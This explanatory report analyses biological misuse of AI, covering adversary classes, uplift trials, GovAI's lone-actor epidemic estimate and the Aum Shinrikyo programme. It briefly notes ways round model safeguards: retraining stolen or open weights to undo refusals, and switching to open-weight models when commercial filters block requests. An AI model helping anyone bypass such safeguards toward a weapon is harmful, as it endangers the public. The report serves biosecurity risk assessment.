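# Threat models for biological misuse of AI by lone actors, small groups and states

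## Adversaries, and the two ways they can reach a model

Biological misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to help make or release a biological weapon, which is a pathogen or toxin that someone spreads to cause disease or death. General-purpose models such as chatbots can explain published science, help plan laboratory work and suggest why an experiment failed. These abilities benefit medicine, but they might also help an attacker. In 2025 several major developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts.

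That finding is about novices. Experienced virologists and governments with weapons institutes can use the same models, and we can infer very little about them from it. A claim that a model is dangerous is incomplete unless it specifies who would use the model. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route, and with what resources.

NIST, the US national standards agency, gives guidance on writing a threat model in the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Its premise is that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone" but also depend on what attackers want, what resources they have, and how well society can defend itself. NIST asks developers to write down, before they train a model, the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model would help with each task, and the resulting harm. Developers then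 compare the model with the tools the actor already has. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

A ranking of AI systems by danger that holds for one kind of user may be reversed for another. *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis's explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, found that chatbots mainly helped people with little scientific knowledge, who needed jargon translated and scattered material pulled together. Experts needed neither, and could at most save time on routine work. Experts could, however, exploit biological design tools (AI models that predict or propose molecules), which beginners could neither set up properly nor judge the output of. Some of this is out of date, because developers have since added chat interfaces to biological software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little research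 on how these interfaces affect the risk from novices compared with experts.

### Four kinds of adversary

An adversary class is a group of possible attackers whom an analyst treats alike because they have similar skill, money, organisation and time. A lone actor is one person, or a cluster of two or three, without an organisation behind them. A small group is a non-state organisation that can divide work among its members, so different people can raise the money and run the laboratory. A state programme is a weapons effort that a government runs or funds. An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access to a laboratory, a model, or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

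"Insider" describes access rather than size, so an insider can also belong to any of the other three categories. A laboratory technician who acts alone is both an insider and a lone actor. An engineer at an AI company who copies files for a foreign intelligence service is an insider working for a state. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass the verification, authorisation and monitoring that outsiders face, and safeguards in the model are less effective against them.

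These boundaries are conventions, and other frameworks draw them differently. NIST puts lone actors and small groups of limited expertise in one profile and individuals with a doctorate or similar experience in another. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which builds on work by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a "moderately capable group" has hundreds of researchers, so most people would call it a company or a state programme. Its "novices" know less biology than an undergraduate and have only basic facilities at home.

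Three friends with doctorates in virology count as a lone-actor cluster if a scheme sorts adversaries by headcount, but as formidable if it sorts them by education. Two studies of "small groups" may therefore cover different sorts of people, and their numbers should not be pooled until someone has checked that the groups are comparable.

### From intent to harm

The way from intent to harm has roughly five stages.

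1. Deciding. Someone comes to want a biological weapon and to believe that they could get one. Fear of being identified holds some people back, as do moral norms and the sheer apparent difficulty of the thing.
2. Planning. The actor settles on an aim and works out what it would take. This is mostly reading, writing and calculation.
3. Acquiring. The actor needs materials, equipment, premises and money, and has to deal with suppliers who may check their customers.
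4. Producing. Somebody has to do the laboratory work, and do it successfully.
5. Releasing. The actor has to get the result to its victims, which is a physical task with difficulties of its own.

Real projects stall and return to earlier stages, and an actor can fail at any stage. AI may help at some of these stages and very little at others. NIST expects models to be better at lowering technical barriers, such as working out a laboratory protocol, than operational ones, such as obtaining specialised equipment. Batalis points out that AI could also have an effect at the very first stage, because the belief that chatbots make weapons easy to build, even if false, could draw in people who had assumed such weapons were out of reach.

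*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown pathways to a weapon. On that view, AI makes certain steps on existing pathways easier or opens them to more people.

### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than with the means already available. A figure for uplift is meaningful only if it specifies both the actor and the baseline. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with a model and others attempt it with, for example, only the internet. The tasks are usually harmless substitutes, because the law, weapons treaties and ordinary caution rule out attempting the real ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies among its priorities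 for biosecurity, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

Much of the argument over the results is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. If laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a novice will still get stuck at stage four, even with help from a model trained on every paper.

Chan and colleagues review the evidence. An early OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically non-significant benefit from GPT-4 over internet access, and an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans written with and without a model. In a much less reassuring 2026 study, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of computer-based tasks than novices with the internet alone. In a randomised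 trial of physical laboratory work with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though there were modest gains on intermediate steps.

These results suggest that AI helps substantially with desk-based work and, so far, much less with laboratory work. The trial is the best of this evidence on production because participants had to do hands-on work. But it tested novices, with models that are now more than a year old, and a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues also cite, assessments of this kind overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, provides some support for that view, since the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists answering in their own fields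 scored 22.1%. The test is relevant because people usually learn troubleshooting by doing it, although answering a question about a failed experiment is different from rescuing the experiment.

None of these studies measures uplift for everyone. NIST advises researchers to recruit participants whose expertise matches the threat actor's, and to look closely at the best performers as well as the average. If a model helps one participant in a hundred a great deal and the rest not at all, the average will look harmless even though that one participant is the person to worry about.

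Uplift also looks different in relative terms than in absolute terms. The invented figures below show this for a case with just two stages, planning and production, in which an AI system helps only with planning.

| Actor | Succeeds at planning | Then succeeds at production | Succeeds at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Novice with AI | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| State programme without AI | 95% | 60% | 57% |
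| State programme with AI | 99% | 60% | 59.4% |

The novice's chance of success quadruples but rises by only 0.6 percentage points, because production remains the bottleneck. The state's chance barely changes in relative terms but rises by 2.4 points. Chan and colleagues make the same argument without numbers. They say that states start from a high base and may gain less in proportion, but that even a modest improvement can matter more when specialists and advanced facilities are ready to use it. If there were five such novices for every state programme, however, the expected number of extra successes would be higher among the novices. Which adversary a developer should worry about most therefore depends on how many there are of each and how much damage each could do, neither of which can be measured by testing the model.

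### Using a model and possessing it

An adversary also has to get at the model, and there are two routes.

The ordinary way to reach a model is through the developer's product. The user types into an app or connects other software to the model, which runs on servers the developer controls. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several kinds, including training a model to refuse harmful requests, automatically monitoring inputs and outputs, and restricting who may use which capabilities. People sometimes talk models out of their refusals, but the developer can watch for this, close accounts and fix the weakness. The Forum covers only the misuse of "legitimately accessed" systems, which is a sensible scope for one document but leaves out the other half of the problem, how to protect the models themselves.

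The other route is to possess the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. If the developer has published the weights, the model is open-weight and anyone may download it. Otherwise, somebody has to leak or steal them. NIST makes much the same distinction between unauthorised use, where someone abuses legitimate access, and unauthorised access, where someone breaks in.

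Once an adversary has the weights, the deployment safeguards no longer apply, because the filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers and there is no account to close. The developer can't recall the copies either. Refusal training is built into the weights, but whoever holds them can undo it with further training. The most promising lasting safeguard is for the model never to have learned the dangerous material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data was ten times more effective against such retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. Even so, Chan and colleagues warn that further training can recover part of what developers filtered out.

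A user blocked by a commercial model's safety filters can switch to an open-weight model, as a harmless case from July 2026 shows. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems and gave the attack records to commercial models. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports that the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators then did the analysis with an open-weight model on their own infrastructure, an option that would also have been open to someone with harmful aims.

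Weight security is the set of measures that stop people from stealing or altering a model's weights. How much of it a developer needs depends on who might attempt the theft, and RAND sorts potential thieves into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief gains whatever capability the stolen model has beyond the best model available for download. Where that advantage is small, weight security adds little protection against biological misuse, since the adversary can download a comparable model instead.

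Developers tie both deployment safeguards and weight security to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for strengthening one or both. The thresholds usually concern what a model can do for someone planning biological misuse. Whether anyone can steal the model is a separate question, because the people able to steal it may not be the ones it would help most.

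A biology graduate with no hacking skill would reach a model through a subscription. The threat model for her has to cover what the product would give her beyond her textbooks, whether its refusals and monitoring would hold against a patient user, and whether she could then do the laboratory work. Better security for the weights would not change what she can get from the product. Refusal training would not stop a hacking team with no interest in biology, such as criminals who want a ransom or a foreign service that wants to copy a commercial rival, because they don't intend to ask the model about pathogens. The threat model for them covers networks, staff and data centres, and a developer could complete it without biologists.

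The two cases combine if the hackers sell the weights or post them online. The graduate then has a copy of a model she could never have stolen, and the developer can no longer see what she asks it. The thief's skill affects how likely the weights are to be stolen, but the biological harm that follows depends on everyone who ends up with a copy.

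## Lone actors in GovAI's estimate of epidemic risk

A biology graduate with an AI subscription is the kind of novice developers worry about. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, estimates the yearly chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic, and how much that chance would grow if AI systems could coach a novice through the work.

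He estimates that the risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Both figures are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. The increase amounts to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, averaged over a great many years with no deaths and a few with millions.

The estimate has a narrow scope. Righetti counts up to five people as a "lone wolf", provided no terrorist organisation or state directs them, so his category is a little wider than "lone actor" as defined earlier. It still excludes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had more than five people working on its weapons. He defines an epidemic as a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, which excludes attacks with agents that don't spread from person to person. He chose novices because they are the least likely to succeed today, so AI could change their chances the most. He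 suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

### Three barriers and how to tell if AI has lowered them

A lone actor would have to identify a virus that would really spread, make it in a laboratory, and keep a covert project going for months without suppliers or the police stopping it. For each barrier Righetti proposes a test result that would count as a capability threshold:

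- Laboratory work ("AI Lab Coach"): a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) to make a known virus within three months.
- Operations ("AI Ops Coach"): STEM graduates with AI spend two weeks on an attack plan, and judges appointed by the US national security community give the plans an average of 7 out of 9. Three-person teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's 2023 exercise.
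- Virus discovery: most judges on a similar panel conclude that a design from an expert team would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.

The 1.0% figure assumes that AI has crossed the laboratory and operations thresholds, and that nobody has added safeguards in response. If AI also crossed the discovery threshold, the likelihood would rise only slightly, to 1.3% a year. Expected deaths would rise much more, from 14,000 a year to about 52,000, because Righetti assumes that the epidemics would be larger.

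The experts interviewed for GovAI's estimate mostly thought that several imperfect barriers, rather than a single decisive one, limit the risk. On this view, removing one barrier raises the risk somewhat, and removing two raises it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The estimate therefore multiplies the stages together.

### The six parameters

The calculation starts with the number of actors (A), meaning people with a given education who could also raise roughly $10,000 to $100,000 for equipment. Righetti took US degree statistics, adjusted them for wealth and for how many older graduates still have relevant skills, and scaled them up to the world. He estimated that there are about 150,000 people with doctorates in wet-lab (bench) biology, 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

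Laboratory success (L) is the chance that such a person could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody interfering. Experts disagreed about this more than almost anything else. Some thought that even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could manage with online courses. Righetti settled on 20% for the PhDs, 1% for the STEM graduates and 0.05% for the others.

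Those percentages already account for people giving up. Of those who put in a month of work, Righetti assumes that about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. His survey data imply that 63% of the successes among STEM graduates would come from people who persisted for at least a year. An AI system that helped only people that persistent would therefore not help most of the novices who might try. To change the total much, it would have to help people succeed within three to six months.

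Operational success (O) is the chance that someone capable of the laboratory work would also manage the rest of the attack, including getting materials, setting up premises, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. Righetti compared this with past weapons plots, leaks by lone terrorists, assassination attempts and high-value heists. These comparisons are loose, and he treats several only as upper or lower bounds.

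The radicalisation rate (R) is the share of people who would, in a given year, put at least a month of effort into making a virus as a weapon. Escalation (E) is the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti puts E at about 20%, by combining judgements about whether a suitable known virus exists, whether the actor would pick it, and whether it would spread despite countermeasures. He withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

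The last parameter is damage (D), the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off. The history of natural pandemics suggests an average of about 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

### Working through the numbers

The table below takes the central values from the body of Righetti's report and multiplies them out.

| Without the new AI help | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
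|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do it (A × L × O) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.585% | 0.156% | 0.026% |

Together, the three groups have a 0.767% chance of producing a release in a given year. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.153%, which matches Righetti's 0.15%.

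Righetti's summary table labels the O row as the share of people who would be caught or otherwise stopped, but the numbers are actually the share who would not be. In the body of the report, he calls the same row a success rate and explains that PhDs get the higher figure because they have more plausible reasons for ordering laboratory supplies. Treating the figures as success rates gives a total of 97,500 capable people, close to the 89,000 he reports, while treating them as failure rates would give about 232,000.

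The row's figures are also inconsistent. The summary gives 67%, 33% and 33%, but the text at one point gives novices 50%. Using 50% would change the baseline only slightly, to 0.19% a year, but if AI had enabled many more novices, it would raise the result from about 1.1% to almost 2%.

For the scenario with AI help, Righetti changes two rows.

| With AI help in the laboratory and with operations | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
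|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success (L) | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| People who could do it | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Yearly chance of a release | 1.17% | 3.43% | 1.04% |

These add up to 5.64%, and a fifth of that is 1.13%. Righetti's simulations gave 1.05%. O does not change, which is surprising in a scenario named partly after operational help. Righetti's explanation is that AI improves people's planning but also lets less able people get as far as needing a plan, and the two effects roughly cancel.

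Multiplying Righetti's central values gives about twice the deaths he reports. A 0.153% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths is about 3,800 expected deaths a year, while he reports 2,000. With AI, the product is about 28,000, while he reports 14,000. He ran 100,000 simulations in which each parameter varied across its range, and his headline figures appear to be the medians. When a few simulated epidemics are enormous, the median is well below the mean. As an expected value, 12,000 extra deaths a year is therefore probably low, since the central values give about 24,000.

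### Where the increase comes from

PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk in the baseline table, despite being well under 1% of the people counted. In the table with AI help, STEM graduates overtake them and account for about 60% of the risk.

A trial of the kind Righetti proposes would measure only one of the changes he makes, the extra 10 percentage points of laboratory success for STEM graduates. That change alone raises the yearly risk from 0.15% to 0.47%. Also doubling the PhDs' success rate and raising everyone else's to 1% brings the risk to 0.68%. It reaches 1.13% if twice as many novices would try once they heard that AI made success more likely. So about a third of the increase follows from the trial result, and two thirds from judgements about people the trial would not test or about how many people would try.

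Even the measured part may be too large. Trial participants turn up because they are paid to, whereas Righetti assumes that only about a third of actors would last three months. A 10-point gain among those who stay would then be closer to 3 points across everyone who starts, plus any extra gain the most persistent people made by continuing for longer. With 3 points instead of 10, and no other changes, the risk would rise to about 0.25% a year.

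The estimates of PhDs' intent and of the death toll contribute most to the width of Righetti's final range, because each spans a factor of 100. The range for the number of PhDs spans a factor of 10, the range for escalation a factor of 4, and the range for operational success among PhDs a factor of 2.5.

### How rare is intent?

The radicalisation rates are tiny, but they apply to so many people that they imply two or three people a year worldwide start trying to make an epidemic virus as a weapon. Most of them would have no science degree and almost no chance of succeeding. A PhD biologist would try about once every 22 years, and these rare attempts account for most of the baseline risk.

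Public records show far fewer than two or three attempts a year. A review of past cases for the report found about two STEM graduates in thirty years who might have pursued an epidemic virus if they had been able to, which Righetti converts to 0.01 per million people per year. If mass murder by virus is about as common as plots against US presidents, the rate would be closer to 0.1. His figure of 0.03 for STEM graduates lies between the two. He also surveyed experts and forecasters, whose answers for PhDs ranged from about 1 to 100 per million. At 100 per million, PhDs alone would cause about two releases a year, which is incompatible with the historical record. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and gives the survey less weight.

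The public record may miss cases, because police forces don't have to report every foiled plot and some people give up before anybody notices. For one toxin, the public record shows about one US incident every three years, but some specialists told Righetti they thought more than ten people a year actually intended to misuse it. If something similar were true of viruses, an estimate of two or three attempts a year would not be absurd.

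If all the rates are ten times too high, the risk rises from 0.015% to 0.11% instead of from 0.15% to 1.1%, but the increase is still sevenfold. This makes the estimate more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding how much society should spend on the problem in total.

### Are the capable people the ones who would try?

Righetti multiplies the number of capable people in each group by that group's average rate of intent. This assumes that skill and intent are independent within each group, so that a STEM graduate who could make a virus is as likely to try as one who couldn't.

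The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Research on lone terrorists finds that many of them are incompetent and give themselves away, which suggests that people who want to cause an epidemic are less capable of it than average. Capable people may also have more to lose. On the other hand, people are more willing to spend a year on something they expect to work, and specialists are more likely to think of it. Righetti partly allows for this by giving PhDs a rate ten times that of STEM graduates and doubling the novices' rates in the AI scenario.

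If capable STEM graduates were three times as likely to try as Righetti assumes, the baseline would rise only to 0.22% a year, because PhDs dominate it, but the figure with AI help would rise to 2.5%. If they were a third as likely to try, the two figures would be 0.13% and 0.67%. The assumption hardly matters for the present-day estimate but matters a good deal for the AI estimate. The AI estimate depends on what happens when skill spreads to hundreds of thousands of people, and there is no past case to learn this from.

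Righetti's own tests show the same interaction. If the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates rises to 10% and everything else stays fixed, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the graduates' rate of intent rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, they exceed 100,000.

### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records at forecasting) then filled in the same parameters and gave their own overall estimates.

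| Median estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | Six experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance with AI help | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with AI help | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The experts thought AI help would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000. Righetti starts from a lower number but reaches 981,000. The baseline for all eleven reviewers was below the experts', so the superforecasters presumably gave a lower one, even though they put the rates of intent somewhat above Righetti's. The experts' medians are not quite consistent, since the chance of an epidemic triples while expected deaths rise by only 40%. This can happen when each median comes from a separate set of answers.

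The medians agree, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because all eleven reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers and reasoning before they gave their own, and people tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen. Individual answers still differed so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. In an earlier survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen his estimates gave answers on laboratory success that spanned several orders of magnitude.

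### What trials with novices have found

The laboratory success rate is the only parameter in the AI scenario that researchers have begun to measure directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned in the previous section. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors, and the trial closely resembles the test he had proposed.

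The participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together stand in for the stages of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or teacher. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

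Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from those counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. This is evidence that these models had not crossed Righetti's 10-point threshold, at least for people like the participants working for eight weeks.

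There were still signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They acknowledged that so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

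If AI multiplied laboratory success by 1.4 for everyone without a PhD, the yearly risk in Righetti's calculation would rise from 0.15% to 0.17%. At 2.62, the top of the range, it would rise to 0.21%. These estimates are rough, because success at separate tasks is different from success at a whole project, but both are far below 1.0%.

The trial also gives a reason to be wary of expert judgement, on which much of the estimate relies. In a companion forecasting study, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear.

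Results on computer-based tasks are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The figure of 4.16 quoted earlier is the odds ratio from this study. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, so novices with AI were right between three and four times as often. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison. The samples were small, with ten people answering the written questions and 47 doing the coding.

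The gap is partly explained by what each study counts as success. On a written question, the AI can supply the whole answer and the participant only has to recognise and submit it. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In a laboratory, the novice has to describe what went wrong, judge whether the model's advice makes sense and carry it out by hand, and the core result counts only if every stage works. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong details on the hardest design task, and that novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing someone do it.

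One of the digital tasks, a long virology problem, supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper at the start, and AI then gave no measurable advantage. They suggest that much of AI's usual benefit comes from finding the right source, but a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

Neither study covers the operational side of Righetti's estimate. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants had no reason to hide. The trial's results may also understate how much AI could help novices, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public as of October 2026.

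### A lone actor need not be a novice

Letters containing anthrax, posted to American news organisations and politicians in autumn 2001, killed five people. The FBI attributed them to one man, Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A review by the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence was less conclusive than the government had claimed, so the attribution is not settled.

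If the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins, an insider with years of specialist experience, carried out the deadliest biological attack by a lone actor in recent decades, the 2001 anthrax letters. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the letters fall outside Righetti's definition of an epidemic. Ivins would have belonged to Righetti's smallest group, the 150,000 PhDs, but would have been far from typical even there. Righetti's figures give an average wet-lab PhD who tries to make a virus about a 13% chance of completing both the laboratory and the operational stages. Righetti considered counting PhDs' access to laboratories through work separately, but decided that its effect on costs was too small to include. For the few who already work with the pathogen they would use, access does much more than save money. They have the equipment and a good reason to be there, so they could avoid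 much of the difficulty behind the 13% figure.

Such a person would need little help from an AI system. Other PhD biologists, working outside their own specialty, might benefit a good deal, but neither trial tested anyone like them. In Righetti's calculation, doubling the PhDs' chance of success in the laboratory alone would raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to 0.27%. That is more than the laboratory trial would imply for all 220 million people without such a doctorate, even at the top of its range.

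## Small groups and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

A small group can divide the scientific work, purchasing and driving that a lone actor would have to do alone. The best-documented group to try this with biological weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that falls outside Righetti's definition of a lone wolf. Aum had money, scientists, its own premises and several years, yet its biological weapons don't appear to have hurt anyone.

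Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of whom were on death row.

### What Aum had and what came of it

Shoko Asahara started Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. These figures come from *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS research. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The sect was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own facilities to make them.

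Aum ran for parliament in 1990, spent millions on the campaign and won almost no votes. Asahara had been telling his followers that they would survive a coming apocalypse, and after the defeat he decided that they should bring it about. That year the sect made an enormous quantity of what it hoped was a toxin and released it at targets in and around Tokyo, but nobody fell ill. It switched to anthrax in 1992, released it in 1993, and returned to the toxin the same year, again without casualties. Some members accidentally exposed themselves to the products and were also unharmed. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a harmful version of either agent.

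Aum released sarin, a nerve agent from its chemical programme, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). For the subway attack alone, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths and Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13.

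The account of Aum's biological work is less certain than this summary makes it sound. Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical attacks, because those had victims, and apparently nobody questioned the key members in detail about the biological work until the CNAS team did. Much of the account therefore rests on what prisoners remembered more than a decade later. Earlier accounts also had problems, and Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, treated the case as an example of misinformation that writers repeat from one another.

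### Did Aum lack hands-on skill?

"You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, as CNAS reported. But he thought someone with the right training could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. He also noted that Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist, while the programme depended on bacteria.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) makes the general case for this explanation. Ouagrham-Gormley developed it in a book of the same title, for which she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a weapons programme depends heavily on specialised knowledge. She considers the lack of such knowledge the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. Scientists acquire much of it by working alongside people who already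 have it, so a programme's success also depends on who works with whom.

She doesn't think AI bypasses the barrier, because new tools create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her.

The strongest counterargument is that much of this practical skill is troubleshooting, which AI models have become good at. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports a test in which models were given laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes and had to find the one that would make the procedure fail. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 45.1% of the time, against 38.4% for human experts. On a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting, the best model scored 76.9% and experts 79.0%. Those models date from the first half of 2025 and are no longer the strongest available. There is also some evidence from real laboratories.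 Chan and colleagues cite junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with the help of an AI system called CRISPR-GPT.

As a virologist working with bacteria, Endo was an expert from an adjacent field, which also makes him a better candidate for this kind of help than a novice. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines, and that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

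The benchmark results should be discounted somewhat, partly because the "experts" on the error-finding test needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience. On a set of problems about cloning DNA, the best models scored 45.5% and experts 60%. More importantly, the error-finding test gave the models a complete written protocol, so nobody had to describe the problem to them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says models can troubleshoot "for people who know what to ask for". The novices in the laboratory trial often didn't know what to ask for.

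AI advice would therefore probably have helped Endo more than the novice trial suggests. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* takes a similar middle position, that models might lower the tacit-knowledge barrier without transforming the risk.

### Management and secrecy

Aum's leaders did much of the weapons work themselves, including driving the trucks. This made the programme easier to hide but limited the sect to the skills of a few of its thousands of members. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same trade-off. This observation is one of ten that *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprinted from the study's first edition.

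The hierarchy let Asahara start and fund a programme on his own authority, but it also put power in the hands of people with poor judgement about the science. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone sect may be the kind of organisation least suited to such work. Ouagrham-Gormley also emphasises management in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, arguing that organisation and social environment determine whether a programme can use the expertise it has, and that secrecy makes this harder.

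Asahara ran the chemical programme too, with the same secrecy and odd beliefs, and it produced a weapon that killed people. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* describes capricious leadership and fantastical thinking on that side as well. So bad management can't explain the difference between the two programmes unless it does more damage to biological work. That seems plausible to me only in combination with the first explanation, because a badly run team can still succeed if its members know the work, and Aum's biologists apparently didn't.

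AI advice would do little for a group whose members lie to their leader, but it might ease the trade-off between secrecy and skill. A group that needs a bacteriologist has to recruit one, and every recruit might refuse, defect or talk. If a model can supply part of what the recruit would have known, the inner circle can stay small, though monitoring by the model's developer could still expose the group.

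### Wrong choices

Aum also made bad decisions that had little to do with laboratory skill. Asahara asked his disciples to name the most potent poison, and their answer seems to have determined the sect's first biological project. The product did not harm the mice members tested it on, but the sect released it anyway. After repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

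Choosing a project is desk work, which is where AI has helped people most so far. A competent adviser might have warned Aum early on that its biological plan was beyond its staff's abilities. The sect could then have abandoned biology and concentrated on chemistry, which Danzig and colleagues consider the more accessible route for terrorist groups. This could have reduced the biological risk but led to more deaths overall. However, Aum had already ignored the results of its own mouse tests, and a model's advice would have mattered only if Asahara had been willing to listen.

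The three explanations are compatible, and Bleek thinks that if Aum had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. If so, an AI system that solved only one of Aum's problems would have changed little. Bleek also attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might need less help than Aum did.

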